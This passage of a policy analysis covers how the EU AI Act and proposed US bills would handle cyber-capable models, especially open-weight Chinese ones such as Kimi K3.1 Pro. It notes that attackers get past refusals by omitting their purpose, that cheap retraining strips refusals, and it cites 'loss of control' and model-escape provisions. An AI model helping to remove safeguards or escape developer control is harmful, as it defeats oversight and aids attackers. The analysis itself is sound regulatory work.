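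The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used open-weight models and how many used resold access to closed ones. The distinction matters for policy because the developer of a closed model can shut down a reseller's accounts. The agency said that the attacks are easy to detect for now, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

#### What a developer can remove before release

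Moonshot did take one precaution by reducing the model's offensive cyber abilities, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. According to Maier, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits and deliberately weakened that ability before publishing the weights.

This is one of the few safeguards that downloading a model doesn't immediately remove, although someone with enough skill and computing power could try to train the ability back in. AISI's December result suggests that the reduction still left a great deal of hacking ability. Both findings can be right, because a model can break into a network using stolen passwords and known flaws, without writing a new exploit.

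Refusals offer less protection. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI found no refusals in its own cyber and biology tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Attackers can leave out their purpose, so CAISI's result on the exploit-writing tasks is probably the better guide to how the model would respond to them.

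### What the EU requires of an open-weight developer

The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

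None of these exemptions applies to a systemic-risk model. Releasing a model for free does not exempt its provider either, because the Commission treats uploading weights to a public site as placing the model on the market. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is a systemic-risk model and Moonshot offers it in the EU, Moonshot has the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic.

#### Is a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro over the threshold?

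A model with trillions of parameters can still fall below the threshold of 10^25 training operations. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Only the parameters in use count in the estimate of training compute. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives:

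6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = about 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the EU's threshold. A hypothetical model with three trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10^24 operations, 10% below the threshold. If the developer used another 1.5 × 10^24 operations for later training, the total would pass 10^25 and the presumption would apply. According to Maier, Moonshot used substantially more of this later training for K3.1 Pro than for K3.

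Outsiders may not be able to work out the total, but the Commission can instead designate a model based on its capabilities. Moonshot could reply that the category is for models that match the most advanced ones, and that K3.1 Pro is months behind. That reply looks weak. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model fourth in the world at its launch.

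#### Four duties that mostly end at publication

Article 55 suits a developer that keeps running its own model. Publishing the weights changes what each duty can achieve:

| Duty | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | The developer can act on the results | The results can improve only later versions |
| Reduce systemic risks | The developer can weaken abilities, train refusals or withhold the weights | It can offer a safer version, but nobody has to switch |
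| Report serious incidents | It can watch its own test users | It depends on victims and researchers to tell it |
| Protect the weights | It can guard against theft | There is nothing left to steal |

A developer therefore has to assess almost all of the risk when it decides whether to publish. Alder, the invented developer with a limit of 25 successful attempts at misuse a year, relied on both refusals and monitoring. If it published the weights, it could not monitor their use, so about 100 of the expected 1,000 attempts would succeed, or nearly all of them if users removed the refusals. Both figures exceed the limit, so Alder could not publish the weights under its own framework.

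The Act doesn't ban publishing a systemic-risk model's weights, and the Code leaves developers to decide how much risk they accept, so a developer that set a high enough risk limit could publish the weights. The AI Office could still challenge a limit that didn't account for publication being irreversible.

#### If the developer refuses to cooperate

None of the leading Chinese developers has signed the Code, and it is unclear whether any of them received or answered one of the Commission's information requests in August.

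The AI Office has the same powers over Moonshot as over OpenAI, including fines and recall orders, but those powers are harder to use against a company with few assets in Europe. CAISI puts Z.ai's revenue for 2025 at $105 million. Three percent of that is about $3 million, so the maximum fine would be the higher alternative, €15 million. A fine that large would hurt Z.ai if the Commission could collect it. An order to withdraw the model could stop Z.ai from offering it through its own service in Europe, but would leave existing copies in use.

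An Italian data protection case shows what might happen when European regulators act against a Chinese developer. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company told the authority that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download its models' weights.

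Pressure on European customers may be more effective. A bank or software company may be reluctant to build a product on a model whose developer is openly defying the AI Office. This gives developers that want European business a reason to cooperate, but it does not stop hackers from keeping copies they have already downloaded.

Some developers try to avoid EU law by excluding the EU from their licences, as Tencent has done for its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. A small European software firm could then have to meet the obligations for a systemic-risk model that it didn't train and may be unable to test properly. Most firms in that position would choose another model.

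#### People who modify a model

The one-third rule for companies that modify a model depends on the original model's training compute, which Chinese developers don't always publish. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier can't find out or estimate its training compute, the Commission's guidelines instead use a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

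Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the amount that triggers a model provider's duties. Retraining the hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens would take about 3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of that amount. A company could therefore publish a version that refuses nothing without taking on any of those duties.

Later training can also add hacking ability. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Two months after Z.ai announced this, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. If another company had done the same post-training with less than a third of the original compute, it would not have become the provider.

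The Commission could lower the fraction, but then many harmless modifications, such as teaching a model Estonian legal terms, would require the same paperwork. A rule based on what changed would fit the risk better. For example, it could apply when the modifier removed safeguards or substantially improved the model's results on cyber tests. Anonymous modifiers would ignore that rule too, but known companies and the sites that host their models could check the models against it.

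### What the US rules cover

The federal review process leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that nothing in the unpublished framework should restrict open models once developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, because it depends on cooperation before release. Companies that want good relations with the US government have a reason to volunteer their models for review, but Moonshot, a Chinese developer, mostly lacks that incentive.

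Kimi K3.1 Pro might otherwise qualify as a covered frontier model, since it performs about as well in AISI's tests as Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June export order.

#### Can California or New York reach a Chinese developer?

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where the company is based, but no court has decided whether California can enforce the act against a foreign developer. The state would have to show that the company had strong enough ties to California, for example by selling subscriptions there. Publishing weights that Californians download would be a weaker tie.

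Many Chinese models may fall outside the act anyway. The hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach the act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Z.ai is also too small for the main duties, which start above $500 million in yearly revenue. CAISI notes that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued from $105 million in 2025, Z.ai would pass $500 million in 2028 and become a large developer in 2029. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is already far above the revenue threshold.

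New York's RAISE Act may reach further because it also covers frontier models "operating" in the state. A model downloaded to a server in Manhattan is arguably operating in New York. But the duties fall on the developer, who may not know the server exists.

#### Proposals to limit Chinese models

The Trump administration has considered several ways to limit Chinese models in the United States. Axios describes a draft order from 2025 under which American companies could host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials also discussed restrictions on technology supply chains and a government advisory against using the models.

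Another option was the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of companies that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. Experience suggests that a listing doesn't cut off American access to a company's models, although Axios describes it as effectively doing so. The department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, on the list in January 2025. Eighteen months later, CAISI, which is part of the same department, downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face to test them. A listing can make it harder for a developer to buy American chips, which might slow its next model, but it doesn't remove published weights from the internet.

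The hosting proposal seems more useful against criminals, since most of them would have to rent the hardware for a very large model. But unlimited liability for breaches would probably drive American hosts out of the business, and attackers would rent from hosts in other countries. A narrower duty to monitor for attacks and close abusive accounts would keep some of the traffic where American companies can see it. This duty could also apply to powerful open-weight models from any country.

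### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of catching up through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. A model trained this way can pick up the original's skills, but it doesn't come with the original's account checks and monitoring.

By late October, the NSA, CISA and the FBI had taken action over distillation, and OpenAI had published its first report on its efforts to stop the practice, according to 佘. Anthropic had repeated its own accusations. Moonshot answered that Kimi K3's progress came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from copying existing models.

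That answer doesn't settle the matter, because a developer can invent a better architecture and still train it on answers from another company's model. 佘's stronger argument is that Moonshot improved its model again after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, while K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. If the Chinese developers had depended mainly on copying, their lag should have grown.

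Even so, K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it may still benefit from anything Moonshot collected before the new defences, and those defences may not work very well. Distillation may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the progress. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with steadily improving its data, algorithms, architecture and training tools with far fewer resources than its American competitors.

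Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 prohibits distillation. AI companies usually forbid it in their terms of service, but a US judgment for breach of contract would be hard to enforce in China. In practice, the companies have to detect the accounts used for distillation, which are hidden behind the same kinds of false names and resellers that spies use.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

The best argument for restricting the most cyber-capable models is that publication cannot be undone. A developer that keeps its model closed can add a filter later if it underestimated a danger, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. AISI describes the risk from publishing a model with dangerous abilities as "persistent and irreversible".

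Open weights also benefit defenders. A hospital or ministry can run a model on its own machines, without sending details of its unpatched flaws to an outside provider. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to a model's weights. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

The June export order gave European defenders another reason to use open-weight models. Those who relied on Fable 5 lost it within hours because of a letter from Washington, whereas a downloaded model keeps working whatever happens to its developer. For a chief security officer in Germany, that alone could be enough reason to keep one as a backup.

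Open models also limit the power of the few companies that lead the field. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told Axios that the Trump administration seemed to worry more about a "closed AI oligopoly" than about Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, warned that leaving open models outside the framework could help Chinese companies.

#### Are such rules pointless?

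*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already closed much of the gap. On this view, governments can no longer limit strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and organisations should concentrate on their defences. Uren saw the same reasoning behind a warning that month from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

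Banning the release of an American model would do little to stop attackers if they can already download a Chinese one that is at least as good at hacking. Amazon's Ergo, for example, scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index of general ability. If Ergo is also no better at hacking, banning its release would mainly take an American-made option away from companies that don't want to use a Chinese model.

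The argument is much weaker for models more capable than any open-weight model. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra tomorrow, defenders would lose months of their lead over attackers, and no Chinese release would have made that loss inevitable. A rule that applied only to models well beyond the best open-weight one would preserve that lead with little effect on ordinary open development. The limit would have to rise each time any developer released a stronger open-weight model, so regulators would need regular tests like those AISI and CAISI already run.

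Such a rule still couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing its next model. Persuasion might achieve a little more, since the company has already voluntarily weakened one ability and waited 11 days between launching K3.1 Pro on its own service and releasing the weights. A wait of two or three months would give software makers time to search their products for vulnerabilities with the hosted version before the weights are released. Moonshot would lose some of its appeal to developers who want the weights immediately, and neither the EU nor the US has offered it anything in return.

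## Bills in the US Congress and what they would change

Federal review of cyber-capable models is voluntary, and any president can revoke the executive order that set it up. Lasting duties for developers would need an act of Congress. Members introduced several bills in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will lapse.

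The most developed proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they published a broad discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July they introduced the part on the most capable models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Six House members sponsor it, three from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to committees on 23 July.

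Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, and it is also in committee. Anthropic has circulated a third text, which Politico published on 16 October. Nobody has introduced it.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Commerce Department sets capability or other thresholds | Over 10^25 training operations |
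| Outside testing | Licensed verifiers assess the largest developers at least every six months | None required | Evaluators assess models every 180 days |
| Power to block a model | Commerce Secretary, by order | None | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Main reporting deadline | 72 hours | 7 days | 72 hours for an evaluator that finds an imminent risk |
| State safety laws | Overrides them in three areas | No override | Overrides them in three areas and limits states' power to suspend models |

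### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, including the threshold for deaths, injuries and damage. SB 53's definition includes a model's help with biological and similar weapons, even when a person directs the attack. The FRONTIER Act adds help with a "cyber weapon", if that help isn't publicly available.

Unlike SB 53, the bill might then require the developer to plan for a gang that uses a model to write attack code and runs the code itself. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". The term would probably cover code that destroys a power station's controls, but not a list of stolen passwords.

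The bill still covers only models above a certain computing threshold. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise that threshold but not lower it, so the bill would not cover a small model trained only for hacking, however dangerous it became.

Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework. Unlike California, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework.

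For the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying it would take a lot of judgement, especially for a cyber-capable model, because the same abilities make it both useful to defenders and dangerous.

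The bill would also require more incident reports than SB 53. It would make any "loss of control" of a covered model reportable, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI might also have had to report many of the more than 80 losses of control it described to California.

#### How an emergency order would work

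The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company uses only internally. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too imminent to wait.

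Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March:

- The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April, after showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- The provisional order lapses by 15 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.
- A final order issued on 10 April lasts until 9 July, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings.

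No court could review the provisional order before the final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A court could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This power would be considerable, but the bill would require more procedure than Anthropic received in June. The Secretary would have to give reasons, state what would end the order and notify Congress within three days. The bill would also make such an order the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

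That clause might not have stopped the June export order. The bill covers restrictions based "in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk, so a court would have had to look at the government's actual reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have argued that the order had a different ground, keeping the models from foreign military intelligence. Anthropic could have replied that the real concern was what attackers might do with the models.

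### Bills for reporting, testing and shutting down

Moran's bill comes closer to regulating hacking ability itself. The Commerce Department would choose which models to cover, giving particular weight to whether they have capabilities that the bill lists as reportable. One is the capability to "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software or infrastructure. A developer would have seven days to report such a capability, even if nobody had misused it.

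The AI Incident Reporting Act also covers a company whose retraining pushes someone else's model over the threshold. It could therefore apply to a security firm that retrains a small general model to specialize in hacking. Neither the EU's one-third rule nor SB 53 covers such a firm. Near misses also count as incidents under the Act if only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm.

Reports would have to name any known or suspected attacker, and the Commerce Department could share them with intelligence agencies. Governments could not use a report to regulate the developer or punish it for the incident, though they could still act on evidence they found independently. This protection should make companies more willing to report embarrassing failures. A company that failed to report could face fines of up to $2 million a day, but the bill would not give the department power to stop a model's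 release.

Moran also joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded, so a strict version of the shutdown requirement might amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

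An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would make federal testing a condition of release and put the Energy Department in charge. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the bill has no standing system for incident reports. A separate Senate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, aims to improve how the government tracks AI security incidents. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed no co-sponsors for it.

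### Anthropic's draft and the reaction to it

Rijo (2026) noted in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page draft doesn't mention Anthropic. But Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to suspend a model, initially for 45 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent and meet California's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

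Safety advocates had expected more from Anthropic, which says it wants strict rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) mainly criticizes the bill for letting evaluators certify themselves and for having the court decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

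Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department also couldn't write standards for evaluators as the technology changed. Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

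*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Cimino's full reply. He said the draft left out some provisions Anthropic would like to see in law. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but the power to halt a model also needed safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the bar for halting a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to rewrite the section on state laws and was open to changing the risk threshold, which he said came from California.

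That last point is accurate but doesn't answer the criticism, because the threshold in Anthropic's draft determines when the government may stop a model, whereas in California it determines which dangers a company must plan for. A model that was helping spies break into dozens of ministries might never meet the draft's threshold.

Cimino also said that the proposed power wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers, but Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. If the draft bars suspensions but leaves export controls in place, the government could use them to cut off foreign users and cause a shutdown for everyone, as happened in June. Anthropic would need to settle this in the text, because a developer would want such a law to prevent a repeat of the June order.

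#### Amodei's November outline

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger system in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

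The outline addresses some of the criticism of the draft, since blocking training would let the government act before a dangerous model exists. But the outline is an essay, and the draft showed how much depends on the standard of proof. Anthropic has also resisted a government power of this kind in negotiations. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a Punchbowl report, says a Senate deal was held up by disagreements with the company, which wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

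### What would happen to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsors' summary lists both laws and Illinois's SB 315 among those the bill would displace.

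The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit, because California might argue that duties it enacted in 2025 aren't new. California would probably lose, since the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise and the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

Federal law would adopt much of California's SB 53, often in a stronger form. The federal penalty would be up to $1 million per day, so a developer that broke its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations. New York would give up more than California, because its new office would lose most of its power to write detailed rules soon after the RAISE Act takes effect.

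The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws without a delayed start date, while giving large developers a year before they had to publish a federal framework. During that year, there might be no framework requirement that either California or the federal government could enforce. Congress could easily fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, because the bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers. But the state would find it harder to use a breach of SB 53 as proof of an unlawful business practice. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also survive, because they don't clearly fall within any of the three areas. That matters because the FRONTIER Act dropped the whistleblower protections in the June draft.

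#### The dispute over a single national rule

The sponsors argue that one standard would protect people in every state and spare companies from "dozens of different legal regimes", according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a "surgical" override of state law, limited to the safety functions that federal law takes over.

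Opponents of overriding state laws worry that Congress would be slower than the states to tighten rules after an incident. California passed SB 53 while Congress was still debating. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal safety framework so far but thought its override made it harmful overall. That override would have expired after three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act's override covers a narrower list of subjects but has no expiry date.

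The case for overriding state law is reasonable where the federal duty is at least as strong as the state one and already in force. It is weaker for Anthropic's draft, which would let neither the states nor the Commerce Department improve the rules.

### Should the government be able to block a release?

Supporters of a blocking power point out that some mistakes, such as publishing dangerous weights, cannot be undone, and that an attacker can copy a company's files in less time than a court takes to schedule a hearing. Mowshowitz therefore argues for "take it down first and we argue about it later". The government already did this with Fable 5, but without a proper procedure. On this view, Congress would be adding rules to a power that already exists, and companies would have less protection if it refused to legislate.

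People who prefer disclosure and audits can cite the same episode against emergency powers. In June, the government shut off a widely used model on evidence it never published. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose office issued that order, and would keep most legal challenges out of court for the first weeks. If the Secretary shut off a model by mistake, defenders would still lose their tools during that time. Reports and audits carry much less of this risk, and they have proved easier to enact. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while more ambitious ones failed.

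Under a law that relies on disclosure, someone may discover an urgent danger but have no power to stop it. A narrow blocking power with fast judicial review seems better. Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's immediate provisional order but let a judge review it within a week.

Critics of both approaches suspect that large companies want regulation because it protects them. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are shaping the rules to serve themselves. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), the journalist Brian Merchant, whose politics are very different from Sacks's, accuses Anthropic of trying to write its own laws.

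The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties wouldn't apply to a start-up that has spent less than $1 billion on AI, so the usual version of this argument, that only rich companies can afford compliance, has limited force against it. Open-weight developers have more reason to worry. They can't monitor a model after publishing it, so a verifier might reject safeguards that it would accept for a closed model. That could favour Anthropic and OpenAI even if nobody intended it. The critics also have a point about who drafts the details, since Anthropic's text would make it hard to suspend Anthropic's own products. But a rule isn't necessarily bad because it serves a company's interests, and leaving the companies unregulated would serve many of their interests too.

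### Would the bills have stopped a state-directed attack?

Suppose that a group like GTG-1002 runs a similar campaign through a commercial account, with damage far below $1 billion.

The FRONTIER Act might improve the developer's preparation a little. A verifier that examined misuse by state hackers could find weak account monitoring and recommend changes. But the bill doesn't require identity checks, and a campaign of this size wouldn't justify an emergency order. The developer probably wouldn't have to report the incident either, because it hasn't lost control of the model or its weights. Anthropic's power to suspend a model would be no more useful than the emergency order, because its damage threshold is just as high.

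Moran's bill would do more after the attack. The Commerce Department would already know about the model's hacking ability, and a report on the campaign could name the suspected group and help intelligence agencies connect it to attacks through other companies' models. The bill makes the capability reportable but not each attack that uses it, though the department could close this gap by adding serious misuse to the list of reportable events. The first victims would still lose their data, and the bill would not require the developer to warn them.

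Now suppose the group downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it on its own servers. The FRONTIER Act isn't limited to American companies, but Moonshot's model may well be under the computing threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold would be more likely to cover the model, and the Commerce Department could designate it under Moran's bill because of its abilities. These measures would have little effect on the hackers, because they would already have their copy.

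The result could be different for an American model whose weights haven't been released yet. The FRONTIER Act would treat releasing them as a change that requires a new public report, including the results of any risk assessment. The Secretary could also block the release if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If the group had been waiting for that model, a block would force it to use a weaker one, steal the weights or go back to buying access under a false name.
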